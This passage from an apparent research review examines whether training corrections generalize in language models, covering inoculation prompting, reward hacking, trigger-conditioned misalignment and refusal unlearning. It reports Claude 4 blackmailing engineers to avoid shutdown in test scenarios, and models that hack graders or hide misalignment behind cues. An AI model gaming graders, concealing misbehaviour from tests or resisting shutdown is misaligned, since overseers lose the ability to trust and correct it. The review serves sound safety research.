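The apparent reason for a behavior can affect what a model learns from it. The control experiment showed this with users who asked GPT-4o for insecure code to teach a class. Two groups developed the idea into a general method called inoculation prompting. During training, they added an instruction that asked for the unwanted behavior, and afterward they tested the models without it.

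Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on simple math problems whose solutions were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations too. They repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When tested without the instruction, the new model answered in English, though often still in capitals. The training responses were the same both times, but in the second run the instruction already explained why they were in Spanish.

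The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it: insecure code, reward hacks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced broad misalignment for all three. The models still learned the narrow behavior, so they wrote insecure code even without the instruction. A placebo instruction with similar wording but no mention of flaws in the code didn't help.

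Persona selection explains this as easily as it explains the classroom result. Tan and colleagues explain it in terms of surprise. If the instruction already makes the behavior likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The two explanations are compatible, and the second leads to a formula.

#### How much is left to learn

In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a simple model of the effect:

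*change in the trait = k × (T\* − T_s)*.

The change is measured without the instruction. *T\** is the level of the trait that training pushes toward, *T_s* is the level the untrained model shows when given the instruction, and *k* is the share of the learned change that remains when the instruction is removed. Suppose the training examples always hard-code answers and the model initially does so 5% of the time. Ordinary training would raise this by 95 points, to 100%. If an instruction gets the untrained model to hard-code 80% of the time, only 20 points are left to learn, and with *k* equal to 1 the trained model hard-codes 25% of the time without the instruction. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was consistently close to 1.

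The formula implies that the best instructions are those that most reliably produce the bad behavior before training. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four of five cases, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so none of the instructions had any effect before training.

Their main experiments covered hard-coding, sycophancy, toxic replies, and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the hard-coding experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed one visible test by returning a fixed value. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model wrote correct solutions more often and hard-coded less often than it did after ordinary training. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse.

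Small differences in the instruction's wording had large effects. When the training data showed a model praising users and agreeing with them, including an instruction to praise the user during training made the model praise less afterwards, but it still agreed with wrong answers. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, while "respond as if" was much less effective. Inoculation could also suppress traits it wasn't meant to. In one test, an instruction to be playful also kept the model from learning empathy, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic.

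#### From imitation to RL

Both groups tested only SFT. *Shallow Beliefs* extends the method to RL with 103 programming problems whose tests are deliberately wrong, so an honest solution can't pass. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on these problems, and in some runs they told it that reward hacking was acceptable. The model learned to hack with or without this instruction, but with it, the model's misalignment ended up about as low as in models that had never learned to hack. The paper also cites a replication at the UK AI Security Institute in which inoculation had no measurable benefit, so the result may depend on the model or the environment.

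In the example of the three characters, an inoculation prompt changes how likely each is to use hack B. Suppose the prompt permits the hack, so the honest worker uses it 85% of the time and the other two use it 90% of the time. After one example of avoiding A and one reward for B, the honest worker then has 68% of the weight, instead of 6% without the prompt. The model still learns the hack, but using it is now only weak evidence of a bad character.

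Developers can write such an instruction only if they know what they are permitting, and hack B is by definition something their graders miss. A general instruction may be enough in some cases, since Tan and colleagues used the same one for three different datasets. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked, and early experiments suggested that its protection weakens with longer training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment can return when the model sees the inoculation prompt again. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

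Prompts could weaken a penalty in the same way. When Tan and colleagues trained a model with an instruction that asked for capital letters, it hardly learned to capitalize, even though capitalizing is harmless. If the prompts in a training run keep telling the coding model not to hard-code, its honest solutions might become weaker evidence of an honest character. If the prompts mention that a monitor is checking, they give the model the training gamer's reason for behaving well. Neither group tested penalties, so the size of any such effect is a guess.

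### Penalizing something good

A penalty can also spread a harmful lesson even if the model doesn't game it, when the penalized behavior was worth keeping. For example, developers building a model for security professionals might penalize refusals on one topic. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested roughly this on two open models with about 7 billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from the Qwen series.

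They collected each model's own refusals on one topic and trained it to make those refusals less likely, without showing it what to say instead. For each refusal, let *ρ* be its current probability divided by its probability before training. The training then minimizes

*loss = (2/β) × log(1 + ρ^β)*,

where *β* is a positive constant. The loss shrinks as the refusal becomes less likely, and it doesn't depend on which response takes the refusal's place. In that respect it is closer to a penalty in RL than most experiments on narrow training are, though the model doesn't generate new responses along the way.

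The table shows how often the Mistral model refused harmful requests of various kinds.

| Subject of the request | Before | After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | After unlearning safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% |

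Suppressing refusals about cybersecurity affected refusals about safety but not about most other subjects. Suppressing refusals about safety, a broader category, more than halved refusals about bias, privacy, and medical and legal questions. It reduced refusals about cybersecurity even more than refusals about safety itself. The two interventions differed in a similar way in the Qwen model.

So a training signal that only pushes a behavior down can spread widely, as the argument for penalties requires. How far it spreads seems to depend on how much the subjects overlap inside the model. In the Mistral model before training, the internal direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the activations on safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with all the other subjects. This fits with Zhang and colleagues, who found signs that spread depends on similarity.

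Mushtaq and colleagues call the result emergent misalignment, but lower refusal rates are weaker evidence of bad character than volunteering malicious advice. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, a jailbroken model also complied with harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned. Mushtaq and colleagues' models refused harmless requests less often too. The Qwen model's refusal rate on these requests fell from 52% to 11% after it unlearned safety refusals. The models may have learned to refuse less in general rather than to be harmful, which would still be a bad outcome for developers who wanted fewer refusals on only one topic.

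Adding examples of proper refusals on the other subjects repaired some of the damage. In the Mistral model, refusals about cybersecurity recovered completely, but refusals about bias only rose from 40% to 57%.

In one failed attempt, the model's behavior looks more like the nearest unblocked strategy. Mushtaq and colleagues first tried to suppress safety refusals in the Qwen model with low-rank adaptation, but the model wrote its refusals as code. They had to train all of its parameters to get compliant answers.

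### Are honest characters common enough?

An optimist can answer the worry about training gamers by pointing out that pretraining text contains far more people who do honest work than people who do it only to satisfy an evaluator while waiting for a chance to cheat. If a model starts with much more weight on honest characters than on gamers, a penalty that removes the cheaters should mostly shift weight to the honest characters, even though gamers avoid the penalty too.

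This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on the size of the head start and on what else training rewards. Suppose that honest workers begin with 1,000 times the weight of gamers instead of 5 times. After ten examples of avoiding hack A, the ratio is about 1,500 to 1. One reward for hack B lowers the ratio to 34 to 1, and a second puts gamers ahead. Real training would take more than two rewards to do this, but the head start is finite, and every reward for an undetected hack reduces it.

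The relevant head start may also be smaller than it seems, because it depends on how often a character is honest in situations that resemble training, where someone is about to grade the work. Scheming AIs may be rare in text, but students who study only what will be on the exam and employees who work harder when the boss is around are not. A model that does whatever its grader rewards is arguably more like these students and employees than like a schemer. None of the work discussed here has measured how common such characters are in pretraining data.

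*Shallow Beliefs* gives some indirect evidence that associations from pretraining are hard to dislodge. Before RL, it trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even under adversarial questioning, and approved more of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents (0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). By contrast, when other documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, an association the model didn't already have, learning to hack made the model more consequentialist.

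The optimist can take some comfort from this, because a strong association between honest work and good character might survive a lot of training too. However, the association that proved durable was between reward hacking and misalignment. As long as it lasts, each hack that the graders miss and reward will keep training the model away from the honest character.

The reply also assumes that training keeps choosing among characters the model learned in pretraining. Højmark and colleagues' o3 results give reason to doubt this, since sensitivity to the grader grew over the RL run, whatever the model's starting point was. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results favor the assumption, because RL on beneficial traits improved behavior in many domains the training hadn't covered. But a capable training gamer would also do well on many of their evaluations.

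Developers could test the reply more directly by measuring reward-seeking before and after a penalty. If penalizing hard-coding made the coding model more honest, its behavior should depend less on its predictions of what the grader will reward. If its behavior depended more on those predictions, the penalty would have taught the model to game its training, even if it had stopped hard-coding answers and altering tests.

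## Does a correction hold outside the situations it was trained in?

A correction can change a model's behavior on every topic and still depend on some feature of the training situation. Training tasks often share a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), an answer format, or a visible set of test files. If the correction depends on one of these features, a coding model could learn not to cheat in any programming language when the feature is present, but go back to altering tests in a customer's project that lacks it.

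### Misbehavior behind a trigger

The best evidence for this kind of dependence comes from bad behavior. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. Ordinary tests would miss this because their questions don't contain the trigger. Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a developer who runs 10,000 test prompts has about a 90% chance of never using it.

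Triggers can also form without anyone planting them. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. They use "conditional misalignment" to mean misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training context. When those cues were present, their models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to the training data.

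Commercial models have milder versions of the problem. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate datasets, each with its own format and phrasing. They found that models from several leading developers had learned accidental links between format and behavior, such as rejecting true facts when a question took a particular form.

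### How clean examples can strengthen a trigger

Mixing bad examples with clean ones might seem a safe way to weaken whatever the bad ones teach. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that it can do the opposite. (Homeopaths believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.)

In their first experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from such data when a copy of itself wrote it. Fine-tuning the original model on these lists alone had no visible effect. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written normally for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Training on Michael's lists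 alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

They then trained on reward hacks. In each bad example, the assistant gamed the stated criterion of a harmless task, under an inoculation prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Every training set had 970 examples.

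| Training data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| All reward hacks | 6.7% |
| 20% reward hacks, 80% clean | 15.7% |

The 20% mixture contained about 194 hacks instead of 970, yet it more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers. The same model's rate was only 4.5% under the ordinary assistant prompt, close to the untrained model's. A developer who tested the hacks alone, or tested the final model only under the usual prompt, would have found almost no misalignment. These figures average the highest rates from three runs per mixture, so they may be somewhat inflated.

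#### Credit for the task and credit for the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression, in which the model predicts how strongly to show a trait by adding two weights, *w_task* for the kind of task and *w_trigger* for the trigger. A bad example contains both and shows the trait, so the weights should add up to 1. Any split that does so fits equally well, including 1 and 0 or 0 and 1.

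Something else has to break the tie. Fine-tuning tends to keep a model close to its starting point, and ridge regression represents this with a cost for large weights. The cost works like a set of imaginary examples without the trait, *a* of them containing only the task and *c* containing only the trigger. With *n_p* bad examples and *n_c* clean ones, we can write the quantity to minimize as

*n_p (1 − w_task − w_trigger)² + (a + q n_c) w_task² + c w_trigger²*,

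where *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones. At the minimum,

*(a + q n_c) × w_task = c × w_trigger*,

so most of the credit goes to whichever weight is cheaper to raise. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*. The task shapes the whole request and response, while the trigger may be a single name, so a small weight on the task goes a long way. Without clean data, the model therefore credits the trait to the task.

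Clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so each one makes *w_task* more expensive. The credit moves to the trigger, whose weight is

*w_trigger = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))*.

The table uses the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), with 5,000 bad examples and clean tasks of exactly the same kind.

| Clean examples | Weight on the task | Weight on the trigger |
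|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The test questions are ordinary ones that contain the trigger but not the training task, so they measure only the last column. The data in the first row looks harmless, although the model has learned the trait for the training task. Adding clean data strengthens the trigger, up to a limit of 0.77 that depends on the number of bad examples.

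The explanation fits several other results. Removing the names from the number lists eliminated the German answers in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried, since the model then had no trigger to learn. Less similar clean data had less effect on the reward-hacking model, which gave misaligned answers 9.7% of the time with general instructions in place of its own answers and 6.0% of the time with math word problems. The effect also appeared in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, which suggests that it doesn't depend on anything like a persona.

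But clean data isn't always necessary. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models only on harmful medical advice, with a request in every prompt to put the answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time when a test prompt included this request and at most 1% of the time when it didn't. The regression predicts only a weak trigger here, perhaps because the tags changed every response and so were more prominent than a name. The models' earlier safety training may also have supplied some contrast.

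### Penalties in recognizable settings

The same reasoning could apply to a penalty, though nobody has tested this. Suppose developers penalize cheating only in training environments with a distinctive test setup. They also train the model on similar programming tasks without that setup, where it cheats and nobody notices. Here the trait is honest work and the trigger is the test setup. A customer's project contains the task without the trigger, so whether the model works honestly there depends on the weight on the task.

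In the regression, 10,000 of these contrasting examples would reduce honest work in the customer's project from 0.96 to 0.10. In the penalized environments, where both weights count, it would fall only from 0.99 to 0.79, so the developers would still see most of the good behavior they had trained for, even though almost none of it would carry over to the customer's project.

This result requires the model to behave worse in the unpenalized tasks. If it works honestly there too, those examples support crediting the task, and the correction should carry over well. Very different unpenalized data, such as poetry, should also do little harm because it provides little contrast. The experiments behind the regression used SFT on small models, not penalties.

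In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) provide the closest evidence that wanted behavior can become tied to a prompt. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on replies that were both French and playful, treating French as the trait to keep. Every training message began with the same request for a playful response. When they tested the model without this request, it had lost much of its French as well as its playfulness. In some cases, a fixed prompt unrelated to either trait also suppressed them.

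Replacing the fixed request with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French and made the replies only slightly more playful. This suggests that developers should vary the prompts and environments in which they penalize a behavior. But in most of Riché and Warncke's other experiments, rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait too. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because irrelevant prompts even made the traits generalize better in one of these experiments, and each result comes from a single training run.

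### What common fixes leave behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in benign data, training on benign data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behavior seems acceptable. All three worked on the usual questions. The table shows the results when the researchers added a cue from the training data.

| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
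|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

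Mixing the bad examples with other data looks like the worst of the remedies. Wang and colleagues' tests, which made it look promising, didn't include a coding cue. With the cue, even a model trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers. Diluting the bad examples mainly restricted the misalignment to prompts that resembled those examples.

Training on benign data afterwards worked much better. It reduced the misalignment rate to 0.41%, which is very low for a model that had earlier trained only on insecure code. The order of training may matter, since the model was already broadly misaligned before the benign training began. This result is the most encouraging of the three for a developer who wants to correct an established behavior.

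Inoculation can leave triggers that are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the 90 answers. When training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the model almost never did so unless a system prompt triggered the persona. The original inoculation prompt triggered it nearly every time, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered it in a substantial share of answers. The rates varied greatly between training runs, and training with a different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so developers can't assume that checking a few similar prompts is enough.

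Including the model's reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment on questions outside the training task. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the researchers tested it on other questions with the same prompt, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when the training data also included written reasoning, which often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.

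#### From chat to tools

In practice, the most important difference in context may be whether a model is chatting or acting as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues summarize an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave safety training to models that had learned to reward hack in RL. After the training, the models showed no misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where they acted as agents. The safety training used RL, so the problem isn't limited to corrections trained by imitation.

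Anthropic also found this gap in a released model family. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools. In fictional scenarios where Claude 4 could use tools, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened mainly because the training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

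Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well, cut its rate of misaligned actions on the test from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also included good ethical reasoning. But training this close to the test didn't reduce misalignment on a separate set of automated audits. A developer who relied on the original test would have overestimated how well the correction generalized.

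Conversations in which the assistant advised a user about an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement with a small fraction of the data, although the assistant took no actions in them. The resulting model also did better in a broader assessment. A simpler change, adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat environments used for RL, also substantially reduced misaligned actions, even though the tools were no use for the tasks. The requests stayed the same, so the correction probably generalized further because the training situations looked more like the tests.

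#### General fixes for specific contexts

General safety data may also fail to correct a problem confined to one subject. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on good advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data, where it was harmful. Their rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, while their answers to the standard eight questions remained almost entirely aligned.

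Adding up to four times as much general safety data didn't reliably help, but good examples about privacy did. Bakman and colleagues found that the models represented the two kinds of question similarly before training, so training shifted both in a similar direction. The similarity that helps a good correction spread can therefore also spread it to situations where it is wrong.

### Good behavior that persisted

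OpenAI's training on beneficial traits is the main evidence that a correction can hold outside the situations it was trained in, since the good behavior spread to many other tests. In terms of the regression, the 95% of the RL data that didn't target these traits would have limited the good behavior to the remaining 5% only if it showed the model behaving worse on similar tasks, and it may have contained few such examples.

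The model became less deceptive when it used tools as well as in conversation, although Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't specifically train good behavior in tool use. The improvement held even counting only the cases where neither model refused (+0.072). This suggests that the gap between chat and action in Claude 4 isn't inevitable.

Good behavior also persisted under hostile instructions. When the models were prompted to give replies that mental health rules forbid, the average score on health tests fell by 0.211 for the baseline and by only 0.032 for the model with beneficial-trait training.

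These results are compatible with conditional misalignment because the studies varied different things. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed the topic, gave hostile instructions and trained the model further on harmful data. Clarke and colleagues added or removed a name or a system prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues changed answer formats, topics and system prompts to match the bad training data. A hostile instruction pushes a model to misbehave and a request for a Python string doesn't, so resistance to hostile instructions is weak evidence about how a model will respond when asked for a Python string.

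After harmful fine-tuning, the beneficial-trait model's advantage was smallest on tests about health, the subject of the bad advice, so the advantage may depend partly on context. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report asking the general questions in a medical setting, where Dubiński's results suggest hidden misalignment would be most likely to appear.
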